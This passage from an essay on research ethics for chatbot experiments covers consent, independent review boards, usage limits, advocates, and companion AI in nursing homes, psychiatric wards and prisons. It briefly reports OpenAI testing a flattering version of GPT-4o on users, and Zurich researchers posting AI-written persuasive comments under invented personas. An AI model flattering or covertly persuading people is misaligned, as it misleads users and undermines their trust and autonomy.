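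That effect is far too small for a friend to notice, and counting words is a crude way to measure mood. Many people were angry anyway, because Facebook had tried to change how users felt without asking them, relying instead on their acceptance of its general data policy. Cornell University, where the co-authors had worked on the study, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review it because Facebook had collected the data. The journal's editor later published a statement of concern, although Facebook had no legal duty to follow the federal rules on research.

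According to the text reprinted in the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007), those rules mainly cover research that the government conducts, funds or regulates. The Belmont commission also deliberately left social experiments for a later body to consider. But the Belmont Report contains a useful test for studies that would fail if participants knew everything. Researchers may withhold information only if the study requires it, any undisclosed risk is minimal, and they have an adequate plan to inform people afterwards where appropriate. Facebook could have argued that it met the first two conditions, but it didn't tell the users afterwards.

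A group of bioethicists defended Facebook's experiment in Nature in 2014. They argued that Facebook was already deciding which posts people saw, and that attacking a published test encourages companies to make untested changes or keep their results secret. This is a strong argument for allowing product tests but a weaker one against reviewing them, particularly when a company wants to find out whether it can change people's moods.

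AI companies now apply different standards to research studies and product tests. An ethics board approved MIT and OpenAI's month-long trial of ChatGPT, and the participants consented. But when OpenAI tried the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small share of users in April 2025, it treated this as ordinary product testing, and it alone decided to launch. In October 2025 it appointed a council of eight outside experts on well-being, who advise the company but don't make its decisions. No large AI company appears to publish a rule requiring outside approval for experiments on users' emotions or attachment.

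Independent review can also fail. Doe's case had gone through two committees. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum to test their persuasiveness, without telling the people who replied. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a trauma counsellor. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding.

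A better board for chatbot experiments could be modelled on the prison rules. Most of its members would have no tie to the company, at least one would represent users, and the board could reject experiments. It could review tests that deliberately change users' moods, their attachment to a chatbot or their ability to stop using it, including any such tests that involve children. It wouldn't need to approve minor changes such as the colour of a button.

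### Limits, renewed consent and advocates

A companion app could let users choose a time when it stops each night, such as eleven. As with a betting limit, they could make the rule stricter at once but would have to wait a day to relax it. This would probably help them more than a break reminder, because they would have decided before the conversation began. The gambling evidence suggests that hardly anyone would look for the setting, so the app should ask every new user, with no answer selected in advance. Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT.

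He could still open another app at five past eleven. A national register would prevent that, but every chatbot would then have to check every user's identity. German gambling companies made about 1.124 billion such checks against their register in 2024. That may be proportionate for slot machines, but not for a service that people use for homework and private medical questions. Unlike a betting limit, a time limit also needs an exception for someone in danger.

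Renewed consent is easier to apply to chatbots. *Tips on Informed Consent*, from OHRP, the HHS office that oversees research ethics, describes consent as "a process, not just a form". A woman who lets a chatbot remember her recipes may feel differently six months later, when it also remembers her doubts about her marriage. The company could ask her again when her use changes, at a quiet moment rather than mid-conversation. It would have to do this for only a few important settings. Users also have to be able to withdraw consent without penalty. If a companion chatbot became colder whenever a user refused to share data, her consent would be no freer than that of a patient who agrees in the hope of keeping his lamp.

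An advocate is harder to provide. Parents can speak for a young child, but a dependent adult has usually not appointed anyone, and a relative who could block access to a chatbot might misuse that power. A controlling husband, for example, could cut his wife off from advice about leaving him. German law lets a gambler respond when someone else asks for his exclusion. A similar right would help chatbot users only if whoever decides is impartial. It seems safer to let capable adults choose their own advocates. An ombudsman could also take up complaints for many users without controlling what any of them does.

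### Too strong for some users and too weak for others

An ordinary chatbot user easily meets the tests for valid consent in *Kaimowitz*. He can judge whether he wants help with a letter, and he loses little by refusing. A rule that treated his consent as invalid would take away a useful service for no good reason.

A thirteen-year-old who uses a companion app at home is free to leave it, but she has none of the safeguards that apply in prisons and nursing homes, and she may be less able than Doe was to judge what she is offered. An adult who depends on a companion app is also free to leave, but the company controls a character he badly wants to keep. If he must accept new terms or lose the character, he is under some of the pressure that the judges saw in the hospital.

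| Person | What refusing may cost | Ability to judge the offer | Safeguard that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who uses a chatbot for letters | Little, since he can switch | Usually good | Clear information and an easy way out |
| Adult who depends on a companion | The character he is attached to | Good in general, but attachment may distort it | Limits set beforehand and renewed consent |
| Thirteen-year-old with a companion | The character, and perhaps her friends' approval | Still developing | A parent, plus limits on what the company may offer |
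| Nursing-home resident with dementia | Company, if staff offer little else | Varies, sometimes from day to day | A representative and an outside ombudsman |
| Prisoner with a prison-run chatbot | Possibly privileges or a good report | Often good, but he is under pressure | Outside review and no effect on parole |

### AI inside real institutions

The last two people in the table really are confined or dependent on staff. Nursing homes had machine companions before chatbots. In an Australian trial published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues studied 415 residents with dementia in 28 homes, some of whom received Paro, a robotic seal that responds to touch. Residents paid more attention to the working robot than to the same seal with its robotic features switched off, but the switched-off seal had some of the same benefits. More recently, RiverSpring Living, a home for older people in the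 Bronx, has tried Meela, an AI companion that phones residents for a chat. Small pilots like this can show whether residents enjoy the calls, but not whether the calls work better than an extra visit.

American nursing-home rules already cover some uses of companion chatbots. A home can't charge a resident for a companion she didn't request, and she has a right to privacy in her electronic communications. The federal definition of abuse includes mental abuse through technology. The rule on restraints is harder to apply. Suppose staff switch on a chatbot whenever a restless woman wants to get up, and she stays in her chair and talks to it. The chatbot isn't a physical restraint, because nothing holds her down. But if staff use it to avoid taking her for a walk, they have the same motive that makes a restraint unlawful. An inspector could check who starts the conversations and whether she still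 gets as many walks and visits as before.

Consent is also difficult because a resident with dementia may mistake the voice for a real friend or forget the explanation by the afternoon. Her representative can agree for her, but staff should still stop if she seems distressed. Similarly, the Belmont Report says researchers should normally respect objections even from people who can't consent.

Whether a chatbot helps or harms psychiatric patients depends heavily on how it is used. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults with various conditions, Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, reduced symptoms of depression by 51 percent on average, a larger drop than among people on a waiting list. The participants lived at home, and researchers monitored the conversations and could step in. Patients who use general chatbots on their own have no such protection. Danish psychiatrists searched the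 records of about 54,000 patients and found 38 whose notes suggested harm from chatbot use, such as worse delusions. The notes can't prove that chatbots caused the harm, and they leave out anything patients didn't mention.

On a locked ward, a patient may tell the hospital's chatbot whatever he thinks will get him discharged, just as Doe tried to seem cooperative. His answers would then be poor evidence of how he felt, and his agreement to use the chatbot would be poor evidence that he wanted to.

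Prisoners have even less choice, because most prisons block the open internet and a prisoner can use only what the prison or its contractor provides. In 2025 Securus Technologies, which runs phone services in American prisons, told MIT Technology Review that it had trained an AI model on years of prisoners' calls to look for signs of planned crimes. Prisoners hear a notice that the company records their calls, but one who objects may have no other way to talk to his children. A user outside prison who dislikes a company's training policy can switch to a competitor.

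A chatbot in a cell could still help a man learn to read or prepare for a job. The research rule on parole would work for it with little change. The prison would have to guarantee that using or refusing the chatbot would not affect his release, and tell him before he first used it who could read what he typed.
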